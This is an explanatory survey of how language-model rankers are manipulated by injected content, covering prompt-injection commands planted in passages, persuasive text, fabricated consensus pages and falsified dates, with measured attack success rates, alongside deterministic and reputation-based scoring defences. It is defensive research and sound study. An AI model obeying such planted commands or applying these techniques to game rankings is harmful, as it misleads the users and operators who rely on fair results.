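# Ranking by language models under injected content, and deterministic scoring as an alternative

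## How AI systems rank items, and how an item's text can change its rank

A ranking system orders items so that a person or another program can look at the first few and skip the rest. Search engines rank web pages, shops rank products, mail programs rank messages and security teams rank alerts. Older systems mostly compute the order from things a program can count, such as shared words, links and dates. Since about 2023, developers have increasingly used large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, for part of the job. In this approach, called model-based ranking, the model reads the items and outputs a judgement about which is best.

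Ranking with a language model often produces better results than the older formulas, because the model can recognise that a page answers a question even when the two share few words. But the model reads text written by people who usually want their items to rank high. Injected content is text that someone puts into an item to change how a model treats that item. One possible response is to return to a deterministic score, a number that a fixed formula computes from named inputs without a language model.

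### One query through three stages

Suppose a shopper asks a shop's AI assistant for headphones for running in the rain. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Amazon product listings to build the kind of pipeline that would handle this request.

A retriever first scores every product in the catalogue against the query and keeps the best ten. Because a catalogue can be enormous, the retriever must use little computation per product. One version of the pipeline uses BM25, a standard formula based on word overlap, and another uses dense retrieval, which compares lists of numbers that a small neural network computes from the texts. A reranker, which is a language model, then reads the ten listings and reorders them. The generator, also a language model, reads the top five and writes a recommendation of three products.

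A language model orders the items twice, once when it reranks them and again when it chooses which to recommend. If BM25 does the retrieval, that is the only stage without a language model. Dense retrieval is an in-between case because its network processes the text, but only turns it into numbers and does not carry out instructions. The number of items at each stage varies between systems. In a companion study, *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used BM25 to find 1,000 passages and passed 100 of them to the reranker.

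An attacker's listing has to be among the ten items kept at the first stage, then the five, then the three. Text that would lead the generator to pick the listing is useless if it dilutes the listing's relevant content so much that the retriever drops it.

### Four ways to ask a model for an order

Suppose four of the retrieved products are A, sweatproof sports headphones; B, swimming earbuds; C, ordinary headphones; and D, a phone case. The right order is A, B, C, D. Developers use four methods to get a ranking from a model, which differ in how much they give the model at once.

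| Method | What the model sees in one call | What it returns | Calls needed to order A to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | One item | A relevance judgement | 4 |
| Pairwise | Two items | The better of the two | 6, if it compares every pair |
| Setwise | A few items, here up to four | The best of them | 3 |
| Listwise | The whole list | A complete order | 1 |

In pointwise ranking, each prompt contains the query, one passage, and a question about whether the passage answers the query. The system compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the model's next word, as *Leveraging Reference Documents for Zero-Shot Ranking via Large Language Models* (2025) describes. If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, a common formula gives a score of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The model never compares two passages directly. The method requires access to these probabilities, which some commercial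 models do not expose.

Pairwise ranking compares items two at a time, so the number of possible comparisons grows quickly. Four items make six pairs, but a hundred make 4,950. Sorting algorithms avoid many of those comparisons, but *SPD* (2026), a paper on faster reranking, still rates pairwise ranking as both the most effective and the most computationally demanding of the methods that need no extra training. It rates setwise ranking as the best balance of quality and computation. In setwise ranking, the model picks the best of A to D, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. If only the top place matters, one call is enough.

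The ranking method also determines which of the model's judgments injected text can affect. Suppose the seller of D, the phone case, plants text in its listing. Under pointwise ranking, the text can raise D's score, but the model scores A, B and C in separate calls, so their scores stay the same. Under pairwise ranking, D appears in three of the six comparisons, and the text can't affect the other three, which determine the order among A, B and C. Under setwise ranking, D's text is in every call until the model picks D. A listwise ranker orders all four items in a single call that includes D's text, so the text could raise D's rank and also change the order of the other three.

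### How an item can pose as an instruction

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2025), a study of setwise ranking, reprints a widely used listwise prompt. The developer's opening sentence gives the number of passages, the numbered passages follow, and a closing line requests the ranking. The model receives the developer's instructions and the passages, which can come from a stranger's product page, as one stream of text.

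An item's text can change its rank through prompt injection, in which the text includes instructions to the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model may follow it. According to the post, this happens because a language model has no internal categories for "instruction" and "data" and only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything that came before.

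The title compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases, in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers fixed that with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the command before the user's input goes in, so the database cannot interpret the input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this fix does not carry over because English, unlike a database language, has no grammar that separates code from data. Developers can still put markers around outside text or label it as untrusted. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such measures useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

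In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) planted two kinds of command in passages that language models were ranking. The first tells the model to stop judging relevance and name the passage that contains a certain marker. The second keeps the relevance task but declares that whatever contains the marker counts as most relevant. Both often worked in their experiments, even on capable models. The researchers attribute this to two weaknesses: boundary confusion, where the model does not separate the passage from the instructions planted in it, and priority confusion, where it drops its original criteria when a conflicting instruction appears.

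Injected content can also persuade the model without giving it any instructions. D's seller could write that experts consider a waterproof phone case the most important piece of running equipment, and cite an invented survey. *SCI-Defense* (2026), which studies persuasive manipulation of rankers, points out that a language model reads the full text of each candidate, so rhetoric can influence its decision but could not influence a word-matching formula. Much of generative engine optimisation, the practice of editing content so that AI answers mention or recommend it, works this way. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that only introduces a made-up criterion for comparing products, which the AI system may then adopt in its own research.

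Persuasion is harder to defend against than commands. A product listing has no legitimate reason to contain a command to a ranking model, so a filter can at least try to detect one. But listings are supposed to persuade, so persuasive text is not in itself a sign of manipulation. Telling a fair description from a fabricated survey depends on whether the claims are true, which a filter often cannot determine from the text alone.

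### Scores without a model

BM25 is the best-known deterministic score for text. For each word of the query it computes

$$\text{idf} \times \frac{tf\,(k_1+1)}{tf + k_1\,(1 - b + b \cdot L/\bar{L})}$$

and adds up the results. Here *tf* is the number of times the word occurs in the document, *L* is the document's length, $\bar{L}$ is the average length in the collection, and *idf* is a weight that is larger for rarer words. The two constants are settings: Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25*, a textbook chapter, gives 1.2 to 2 as reasonable for $k_1$ and 0.75 for *b*. With $k_1$ at 1.2 and a document of average length, one occurrence of a word multiplies its idf by 1, two occurrences by 1.375 and ten by about 1.96. The multiplier never reaches 2.2, however often the author repeats the word.

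Other formulas account for an item's source and age. A source weight is a number that sets how much an item counts based on its origin. For example, *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms* (2019) describes a scoring scheme for MISP, a platform on which organisations share warnings about cyberattacks. Each warning gets a base score from 0 to 100, which combines its labels with confidence in its source. The score then falls over time.

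That last step is recency decay, and its shape is a design choice. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, uses a half-life:

$$\text{score} = 0.7 \times \text{similarity} + 0.3 \times 0.5^{\,\text{age}/14}$$

with age in days. An item with similarity 0.8 that is 28 days old scores 0.56 + 0.075 = 0.635, and loses to an item with similarity 0.7 from today, which scores 0.49 + 0.30 = 0.79. (Grofsky's similarity figure comes from a small neural text model, so strictly only the recency half is deterministic.) A half-life takes away most at the start. *Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (2018), an earlier MISP paper, prefers a curve that stays high and then drops. Its example is the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, which starts at 80, takes about 48 days to lose half its score and reaches zero at 60.

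Real systems combine these parts. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) describes a memory for AI assistants that scores stored facts with a multi-field version of BM25, where a match on a named entity counts 2.5 times as much as a match in ordinary text. The score also accounts for recency, with a 30-day half-life.

A scoring formula without a language model cannot follow a command planted in an item, but the item's author still controls some of the numbers the formula uses.

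| Input | Can the item's author write it? |
|---|---|
| Words in the title and body | Yes |
| Length of the item | Yes |
| Rarity of a word in the collection | Only by adding many items |
| Source weight | Not if the operator assigns it, though the author may be able to post on a trusted site |
| Date stated in the item | Yes |
| Time at which the system received the item | No, but the author can choose when to post |

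In the half-life example, the author of the 28-day-old item could change its date to today. This would raise its score from 0.635 to 0.86 and move it into first place, even though its argument stayed the same. A formula is vulnerable to manipulation to the extent that it relies on fields an attacker can write or influence.

### What attackers want and what they can reach

The obvious aim is to promote an item, as when the seller of D wants first place. Others want to lower a rival's rank, which they can attempt from their own listing, or from a review on the rival's page if the model reads reviews. An intruder would like the alert about the intrusion to land at the bottom of a security team's queue, and may have written parts of that alert, such as a file name or the text of an email. An attacker can also flood the system with items to push good ones out of the top ten, even if none of the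 added items ranks especially high.

Attackers' options depend on where they can write. Luo and colleagues grade attackers of AI research tools by this access. Many can only publish their own pages, which must then compete for retrieval. Some can change a page that already ranks well by adding a forum comment or editing an encyclopedia entry. This lets them benefit from the reputation of a site they do not run, and one attack in the survey changes only about 13 words. A few can insert entries directly into search results, for example through advertising slots.

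A research tool that cross-checks its sources may discount one odd page, but an attacker can plant a group of pages that cite each other to fabricate a consensus. One experiment in the survey mixed 770 such pages into a collection of about 72,000 clean ones.

Attackers also differ in what they know. An outsider usually knows neither the exact query nor which model will read the page. A fixed planted command requires no access to the model, as Yin and colleagues note in their pipeline study. Some attacks use a second language model to refine the text over several rounds, which requires the attacker to see the target's answers. The most demanding attacks compute the text from the target model's internal weights, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial system. Luo and colleagues argue that success rates from different studies are not comparable unless each study states what its attacker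 could do and know. This seems right, and it applies to most of the success rates reported in this field.

### Measuring an attack

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the injected item gets the place the attacker wanted. Qian and colleagues had a model choose between passages, then planted text in a passage it had not chosen and repeated the comparison. With the mid-sized model Qwen3-8B, the task-replacing command reversed 3,742 of 4,096 pairwise choices, an attack success rate of 91.4%.

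Qian's team and Yin and colleagues, who repeated the experiment, both count only runs in which the model gave a usable answer, so their reported attack success rates can be higher than the rates across all attempts. In one listwise test of the repeat, Llama-3.3-70B put the attacked passage first in 1,595 of 2,919 usable answers (54.6%), or 38.9% of all 4,096 attempts. An unusable answer doesn't help the attacker, but it still leaves the operator without a ranking.

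Researchers measure how much the user loses with nDCG@10, which scores from 0 to 1 how well the first ten results put relevant items on top. It divides each item's relevance grade by the base-2 logarithm of one more than its position, so that lower places count for less. It then adds the results and divides the sum by the sum for the best possible order. If A, B, C and D have grades 3, 2, 1 and 0, the best order gives 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 + 0 = 4.76. If D, the phone case, moves to the top and the others each drop one place, the sum is 0 + 1.89 + 1 + 0.43 = 3.32, and nDCG is 3.32 / 4.76, or about 0.70. If B's seller gets past A instead, nDCG only falls to 0.92. Success rate doesn't reflect this difference, since both attackers reached first place and so both have a rate of 100%.

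Reranking with a language model can improve search results when nobody is attacking. On a standard set of web search queries from 2019, Yin and colleagues measured an nDCG@10 of 0.506 for BM25 alone and 0.746 after reranking with Qwen3-14B, the best of the models they tried.

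## Theory: what a deterministic score guarantees, and how its inputs can be gamed

The case for deterministic scoring as a defence against injected content is that no change to an item's text can change the result if the text never enters the formula.

Suppose a news assistant orders articles by a score $S = f(w, r)$, where $w$ is a source weight that the operator assigns and $r$ is the time at which the operator's server received the article. If an attacker replaces an article's text, neither $w$ nor $r$ changes, so its score stays the same. The other articles keep their scores too, because the attacker's text is not among their inputs. The order therefore stays the same whether the new text contains a command, an invented survey or a string computed from a model's internal weights. This argument also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas a filter has to recognise an attack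 to stop it.

The formula's inputs must not depend on the article's text, and this is easy to get wrong. If a language model fills in a "topic" or "importance" field by reading the article, and the formula uses that field, the text can still affect the score. The same is true if the software takes the source's name from a byline on the page instead of from the address where it fetched the page.

### Why determinism is not enough

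BM25 always gives the same score for the same inputs, but a seller can still raise a listing's score by repeating a query word, so determinism alone doesn't protect a ranking from manipulation.

Developers can also make a language model deterministic by having it always choose the most probable next token, so that identical input produces an identical ranking. Determinism doesn't stop injection, because the attacker changes the input. It may even help the attacker, since planted text that works once should work every time the same query brings up the same items.

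A lottery that draws the order at random is not deterministic, yet injected content has no effect on it. So determinism is neither sufficient nor necessary for resistance to injected text. The protection comes from ranking independently of the text. Determinism has other benefits, since an operator can recompute the score and explain it.

### The items that reach the formula

The guarantee also depends on how the system picks the items to score. Suppose BM25 selects 100 articles and the formula then orders them without using their text. An author can get an article selected by repeating the query's words, and the article then benefits from whatever weight the formula gives its source. An attacker can also fill the 100 places with their own articles, so that the formula never scores the good ones.

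An operator can close this gap by selecting candidates without using their text, for instance by taking everything that arrived from a list of sources in the past three days. That could work for a news feed or a queue of security alerts, but not for a shop with a million products, because source and age don't show whether a product is a pair of headphones or a phone case. The shop has to use the products' text to match them to a query, so the guarantee is weaker. The text can affect whether an item becomes a candidate, but not the order of any two candidates.

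### A worked example

Take a score that multiplies source weight by a recency decay with a half-life of 24 hours:

$$S = w \times 2^{-\text{age}/24\text{h}}$$

Three articles are in the running.

| Article | Source weight | Age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| News agency report | 1.0 | 12 hours | 0.707 |
| Trade site article | 0.6 | 2 hours | 0.566 |
| Unknown blog post with injected text | 0.2 | 1 hour | 0.194 |

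The blog post comes last, and its author can't improve on that by rewriting it.

All three scores halve every 24 hours, so the ratio between any two of them never changes. A higher weight therefore offsets a fixed age difference, equal to 24 × log₂ of the ratio of the weights, in hours. To outrank the agency report, an article on the trade site would have to be 17.7 hours newer, and a post on the blog 55.7 hours newer. The trade site's article is only 10 hours newer, so it stays in second place as long as both are being ranked.

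### Giving the model a limited say

A language model can tell a thorough article from a thin one, so an operator may still want to use some of its judgement. One compromise is to add a model term *m* to the score, limited to between 0 and 0.1. Ordinary code outside the model has to enforce the limit, so that an answer of 50 counts as 0.1.

Suppose article A leads article B by more than 0.1 before the model has its say. Then

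$$S_A + m_A \;\ge\; S_A \;>\; S_B + 0.1 \;\ge\; S_B + m_B$$

and A stays ahead. In general, an item cannot overtake one that leads it by more than the cap, whatever its text contains. This holds even if a listwise model reads both articles together and B's text drives A's term down to zero, because the first step already assumes the worst for A. If the model could also subtract up to 0.1, the lead would have to exceed 0.2.

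In the example, the agency report leads the trade site by 0.141 and the blog by 0.513, so neither the trade site nor the blog can take first place through its text. Even with the full model term, the blog post scores 0.294 and is still last.

This protection weakens over time, however, because the scores decay while the cap on the model's term stays fixed. About 12 hours later, the agency's lead over the trade site has shrunk to just under 0.1, and a full model term can reverse their order. Letting the model multiply each score by a factor between 1 and 1.1 instead avoids this problem. An item then cannot overtake one whose score is more than 10% higher, and this limit holds over time because decay does not change the ratio between scores. The agency's score is 25% higher than the trade site's, so the agency stays ahead.

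### Breaking the example through its inputs

The bound applies only to a given lead, which an attacker may be able to shrink. Suppose the trade site lets the public post, and the operator gives those posts the site's full weight of 0.6. A brand-new post starts at 0.6, and the full additive model term raises it to 0.700, just under the agency's 0.707. The bound held because the agency's lead before the model term was 0.107, slightly more than the 0.1 the term can add. After another 21 minutes, the agency report's score decays to 0.700, so an attacker who waits slightly longer than that before posting can take first place.

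The attacker has a faster way if the system calculates age from the date stated in the item. Dating the post 12 hours ahead makes its age −12 hours and its score 0.6 × 2^0.5 = 0.849, which exceeds the agency's score before the model adds anything. The formula doesn't cap the score for future dates, so a date three days ahead gives 4.8.

Treating negative ages as zero would stop future dates, but not the relabelling of an old article as today's. Using the time of receipt stops both, but an old document that the system collects late will look new. An attacker could also still delete a post and submit it again every few hours. To catch that, the system has to compare the texts of posts to find near-duplicates, and the attacker could try to defeat the comparison by rewording.

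The largest drawback is that a score that ignores the text blocks honest authors as much as those who inject text. If the blog post contained no injected text and were a true scoop, with documents that no one else has, it would still score 0.194 and come last. For the scoop to overtake the agency on the strength of its content, the operator would have to raise the model's cap above 0.513, and injected text on the same blog could then overtake the agency too.

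### When the source weight is itself a score

An operator can realistically choose the weights by hand for a few hundred news sites, but not for the whole web or a marketplace with thousands of sellers. Larger systems often compute reputation from links, ratings or past dealings. These inputs come from other participants, so an attacker can manipulate them by pretending to be many participants, which is called a Sybil attack. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recounts an early result by Douceur that nobody can prevent such attacks without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions.

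Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, treated participants as points in a network, with a link wherever one endorses another. They proved that no symmetric reputation function is safe from fake identities. Traupman explains that a reputation function is symmetric if relabelling the participants leaves the scores unchanged, which means that only a participant's position in the network counts and nobody has special standing from the start.

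Any symmetric function that ranks some members above others can be gamed by copying the network. Suppose Mallory ranks below Alice, the most trusted member. Mallory creates a fake account for every member and links the fakes in exactly the same pattern as the real accounts. The network now has two identical halves, and one of Mallory's fakes occupies the same position in the second half as Alice does in the first. A symmetric function has to give both the same score, so Mallory, through that fake, ties with Alice without earning any real endorsements.

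*Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Loiseau (2016), gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which a single extra identity is enough and copying the whole network is unnecessary. PageRank, the best-known formula for scoring web pages by their links, is therefore not safe from this kind of manipulation.

PageRank scores a page by the share of time a hypothetical surfer spends on it while following links at random and occasionally jumping to a random page. This share equals one divided by the average number of steps between visits. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) explains how a page can raise its score by shortening the time between visits. If the page links only to one partner page, which links only back, the surfer returns in two steps unless a jump comes first. With the usual 15% chance of a jump at each step, the surfer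 completes this loop with probability 0.85² = 0.7225. By the paper's formula, the average time between visits is then about 28% of what it would be if the surfer rarely returned before jumping, so the page's score is about 3.6 times as high.

### Anchoring trust in chosen starting points

Hopcroft and Sheldon's remedy resembles the independence argument, but applies to links instead of text. They score a page by the probability that the surfer reaches it before the first jump. The page's outgoing links affect only where the surfer goes after reaching it, so the page cannot use them to change its own score.

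A page can still hurt others by removing links that sent the surfer to them. Hopcroft and Sheldon proved that this damage can't exceed the page's own score, so changing its links never lets a page overtake one with at least twice its score. As with the capped model term, an attacker has some influence but can't overcome a large enough lead.

Fake pages still help the attacker in one way. If the surfer can start from any page, an attacker who owns most of the pages owns most of the starting points and can direct the surfer from there. In the extreme, the attacker's page reaches a score of almost 0.85 and everyone else's falls to zero. The defence is to let the surfer start only from a fixed set of trusted pages, so that fake pages receive no starting probability. Hopcroft and Sheldon count such systems as immune to the attack.

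Choosing trusted starting points breaks the symmetry that Cheng and Friedman's impossibility result depends on. They also gave conditions under which such asymmetric functions are safe. In Mallory's case, the copied half of the network contains a copy of the trusted starting point, but no trust flows out of that copy because it was not itself chosen as a starting point.

One family of safe scores treats trust as a flow from a starting point through endorsements, each of which can carry a limited amount. An account's score is the largest flow that can reach it. Trust can reach Mallory's fake accounts only through the few endorsements that honest users have given Mallory, so no fake can score higher than the total those endorsements can carry. *Anduin* (2026), a design for a marketplace of AI agents, uses this idea to cap a seller's score by the buyer's own past dealings.

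Loiseau's slides distinguish between preventing an account from raising its own score and preventing it from raising its own rank. The flow method prevents only the first. Suppose Mallory receives a flow of 5, while Bob receives 5 through Mallory and 4 from elsewhere, for a total of 9. If Mallory cuts the connection to Bob, Bob falls to 4 and Mallory moves ahead with an unchanged score of 5. PathRank, which ranks accounts by how short a path of trust connects them to the starting point, prevents both. An account that depends on Mallory for its path is further from the starting point than Mallory, so it already ranks lower.

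These guarantees are narrower than they may sound. *MeritRank* (2022) finds that three kinds of score previously reported as tolerant of fake identities are vulnerable under its own definition of a Sybil attack. For example, a score based on random walks can give some reputation to every fake identity along a path. An attacker who wants several of the top ten places may care more about getting reputation for many accounts than about any single account's score.

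Many network defences assume that honest participants rarely endorse fake ones. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites work by Schoenebeck and colleagues showing that attacks on the edges of a network, where members have few connections, can defeat some of these defences. No formula helps if a trusted site lets strangers post under its name, as the trade site did above.

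Anchored scores also put newcomers at a disadvantage. An unknown source has no path from the trusted set, so it starts near zero, just as the blog started with a weight of 0.2. The same 2026 paper describes an analysis by Friedman and Resnick, who found that when anyone can discard a bad name and take a new one, a system has to distrust all new names, including those of honest newcomers. They proposed free but irreplaceable identities, which would remove the need for that distrust, but someone has to issue them. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) treats the contest between rankers and spammers as a game in which the ranker has to weigh resistance to spam against distortion of the ranking.

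### When authors respond to the ranking

Authors who want a high rank will look at the current ranking and adjust their text, even if none of them cheats. This affects any ranker that uses text, including a retrieval stage that runs before a text-free score.

Search engines have traditionally followed the probability ranking principle, which puts the documents most likely to be relevant first. This policy is optimal for a fixed collection under standard assumptions. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, proved that it can stop being optimal once authors adapt their documents to the ranking.

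In the simplest model, two publishers each write one document and users only look at the top result. Two-thirds of queries are about topic 1 and one-third are about topic 2. If both publishers write about topic 1, each comes first for half of those queries and wins one-third of all users. A publisher who switched to topic 2 would also win one-third, so neither has a reason to switch. The third of users who ask about topic 2 then find nothing relevant, although the publishers could have served everyone by covering one topic each. With these documents, no ranking rule can rule out an outcome this bad.

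A different rule can help if publishers may also write a mixed document that covers both topics. Suppose a mixed document gives readers 0.9 times the value of a dedicated one. Under the probability ranking principle, a dedicated document on topic 1 ranks above a mixed one for queries on topic 1. A publisher who switched to a mixed document would therefore win only the queries on topic 2, for a payoff of 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30. This is less than the 1/3 the publisher gets by staying on topic 1, so neither publisher switches.

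At these values, Ben Basat and colleagues' alternative puts the mixed page first about 29% of the time for queries on topic 1. Switching to a mixed page now yields 0.47, so it is no longer stable for both publishers to write about topic 1. In the worst stable outcome, users receive about 91% of the best achievable value instead of 67%. Some searches return a slightly worse top result, but over time the collection covers more of what people ask about.

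The model also allows for publishers who differ in skill. One publisher might write excellently on two topics, while a rival writes almost as well on the first but very poorly on the second. If the first topic suits the better writer even slightly more, that writer will choose it and always rank first. The rival then gets no readers, and the second topic has no good page. In the worst case, users get about half the possible value. With two publishers, choosing the top result by coin flip whenever the weaker page is at least about 68% as good as the stronger one reduces the worst-case ratio of best possible to actual value from 2 to 1.683.

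The model assumes that publishers earn more when readers are better served, so it doesn't cover publishers who lie or plant commands. But it shows that choosing the best ranking rule for today's documents can lead to worse documents tomorrow. It also weakens the case for valuing determinism for its own sake. An operator could flip a coin between items with close scores and keep the independence guarantee, as long as neither the scores nor the coin depends on the text. On the other hand, Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz proved in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* that under the probability ranking principle, authors who keep making changes that benefit themselves eventually reach a stable state.

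### A ranking competition among students

Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, tested how authors respond to rankings by having 52 students compete for course credit. The competition covered 31 queries over eight rounds, with five or six students per query. Students wrote plain texts of up to 150 words and revised them after seeing each round's ranking. The ranker was a fixed function, trained beforehand by machine learning. It used features such as the share of query words in the document and the variety of its vocabulary. The researchers kept the function and its features secret.

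The students gamed it anyway by imitating earlier winners. Documents that lost several rounds before winning one grew increasingly similar to earlier winners, in features that the students did not know the ranker used. Adding query words was associated with winning and removing them with losing, whether or not the previous winner had used those words. This happened even though the researchers penalised documents that human judges considered keyword-stuffed, and put exact duplicates last.

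The researchers could then predict, without using the ranking function, which previous losers would win the next round. Their best predictor used only how each document had changed and how similar it was to the last winner. It classified 87.8% of documents correctly, compared with 75.3% for a rule that predicted every document would lose. Most students could not hold first place for more than three rounds in a row.

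Raifer and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for the copying. Suppose an author believes that each feature has a single best value, and that a document's score falls as it moves away from that value in either direction. The last winning document is then the best available clue to those values. Other authors minimise their possible regret by moving their documents towards it, while the winner should change nothing. *Competitive Retrieval* (Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2024) later described the result as herding, in which the documents competing for a query grow alike.

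The experiment's ranker was neither BM25 nor a large language model, and its participants were students working for grades, not professional spammers. Still, the experiment suggests that keeping a formula secret gives little protection if the formula uses text and authors can see the rankings. If a score ignores text, authors can copy only what it measures, such as posting at the right time or on the right site.

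### Why a partial defence can encourage attacks

Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, studies when competing sellers would choose to attack, modeling their choice as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by attacking but both lose if both attack. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) had observed such a dilemma in experiments.

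Two sellers share a market worth 1 in each period. If neither attacks, each gets half. A lone attacker pays a cost *c* and captures the whole market with probability *p*, the attack success rate. If both attack and both succeed, they split a market reduced to a fraction *β* of its value, because users trust the degraded results less. After the first attack, both sellers attack in every later period.

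Peace lasts if the sellers care enough about the future. If *δ* is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period, Hu's condition for peace is

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{p - 2c}{p + (1-\beta)\,p^2}$$

Raising the cost of an attack always makes it easier for sellers to leave each other alone, but lowering the success rate can make it harder. For example, with a cost of 0.02, a *β* of 0.4 and attacks that succeed 90% of the time, the required *δ* is 0.62, so sellers with a *δ* of 0.65 don't attack. If a defence cuts the success rate to 50%, the required *δ* rises to 0.71 and the same sellers start attacking. They stop again only once the success rate falls below about 13%.

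This happens because a lower success rate reduces the gain from the first attack but also makes the mutual attacks that follow less destructive, since both now succeed together 25% of the time instead of 81%. In this range the second effect is larger. Hu also identifies "futile defense" regions. If attackers can choose the strength of their attack, the most profitable success rate in this example is about 45%, so a defence that caps success at 60% doesn't reduce what an attack can earn.

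The paradox depends on permanent retaliation. Hu also analyses sellers who retaliate for a single round, and finds that with a fixed attack cost, a lower success rate always makes cooperation easier. The model assumes that each seller can see whether the other has attacked, whereas real sellers mostly see rankings and traffic. Hu acknowledges this and notes that poorer information would make cooperation harder. An attacker who fears no retaliation, such as an intruder trying to bury a security alert, gains less as the success rate falls. The result therefore doesn't justify leaving a ranker undefended, but it does suggest that halving the success rate may not halve the number of attacks.

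Attack costs look more worrying. Hu cites experiments in which an attack required roughly $15 to $450 in model calls, depending on the provider. For a seller who earns $100,000 per period from the relevant queries, even $450 gives a *c* of only 0.0045. If weak attacks cost almost nothing, some are still profitable at success rates close to zero.

A score that doesn't depend on the text reduces the success rate of text edits to zero, which no partial defence does. Attackers then have to manipulate the score's other inputs, some of which are much harder to change than others. Changing a stated date takes almost no effort, while earning endorsements from a trusted set of sources may take years.

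## Experiments that inject text into a single ranking model

Hu's model of competing sellers takes the attack success rate as given. To measure that rate, researchers give a language model a few items, insert text into one of them and record where the model ranks it. These experiments skip the retriever, so the injected item always reaches the model, which it may not do in a complete search pipeline.

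### Two fixed commands

Qian and colleagues took their passages from the TREC Deep Learning collections of 2019 and 2020, which contain web search queries and passages that human assessors graded for each query from 0 (irrelevant) to 3. The model received two passages with different grades in pairwise tests, and four passages in setwise and listwise tests. They ran up to 4,096 trials for each combination of model, ranking method and command, and attacked a low-ranked passage in each trial.

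Qian and colleagues use two injected commands. One replaces the relevance task with a search for a marker, and the attacker must know what kind of answer the ranker expects, such as "A" or "B", to use it. The other redefines relevance and works without that knowledge, and they consider it the more practical threat.

The table gives their success rates on the 2019 queries, in percent.

| Model | Pairwise, task replaced | Pairwise, relevance redefined | Setwise, task replaced | Setwise, relevance redefined | Listwise, task replaced | Listwise, relevance redefined |
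|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 3 | 92 | 69 | 16 | 29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91 | 27 | 72 | 62 | 20 | 29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85 | 98 | 91 | 97 | 49 | 93 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99 | 95 | 92 | 97 | 52 | 98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99 | 92 | 96 | 91 | 45 | 96 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100 | 71 | 98 | 91 | 95 | 98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 59 | 100 |

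Injected text that redefined relevance worked almost every time on Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini, whichever ranking method they used. (The number before "B" in an open model's name is its size in billions of parameters.) The two listwise figures for Gemma-3-27B are based on fewer than 300 usable answers each, while every other figure is based on more than 3,400.

Yin and colleagues repeated the tests with the published code. Their pairwise and setwise success rates differed from the originals by less than 6 percentage points on average. Listwise rates for the task-replacing command differed by about 10 points, mainly because the original command contained an error that led models to give invalid answers. After consulting Qian's team, they used a corrected version, which succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini 40% of the time instead of 59%.

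Some individual results changed much more. Redefining relevance worked on Qwen3-8B in 8% of pairwise tests instead of 27%, and in 84% of setwise tests instead of 62%. Single figures for the small models therefore deserve little weight, but the rates for the large models stayed very high.

### Larger models and weaker models

Qian and colleagues concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable, which may be because models that are better at following the developer's instructions are also better at following the attacker's. In the pairwise results, the table supports this conclusion for the command that redefines relevance, whose success rate rises from 3% on the smallest Qwen3 model to 95% on the largest, but not for the command that replaces the task, which worked nearly every time on the smallest model.

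Yin's team tested more model sizes. Success rates rose fairly steadily with size in the Gemma-3 family but varied irregularly in the Qwen3 family. For example, redefining relevance worked in 75% of pairwise tests on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and in 3% on the one with 1.7 billion.

A low success rate can also mean that the model is bad at ranking. The two commands succeeded only 8% of the time on Gemma-3-1B, but that model could barely follow instructions at all. It often failed to give valid answers, and its rankings were far worse than BM25's even without an attack.

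In one of Qian's own experiments, however, the larger model was less affected. The researchers collected the top ten Google results for each of ten popular queries and planted the redefining command in the page that the model ranked last. Depending on the wording of the ranking prompt, the attack shifted the page by an average of 2.1 to 4.7 places with Llama-3-8B, but only 0.8 to 2.3 places with the much larger Llama-3-70B. Ten queries is a small sample, but full web pages are closer than short passages to what a search assistant reads. It seems safer to treat the size effect as a finding about fixed commands in short passages than as a general law.

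### Where the command stands, and in how long a text

Most of these commands were at the end of the passage. Qian and colleagues also tried putting them at the start, found that the attack still worked, and concluded that position doesn't matter. But in their results for Qwen3-32B, the redefining command had a pairwise success rate of 95% at the end and 59% at the start. Yin's team got almost the same two rates.

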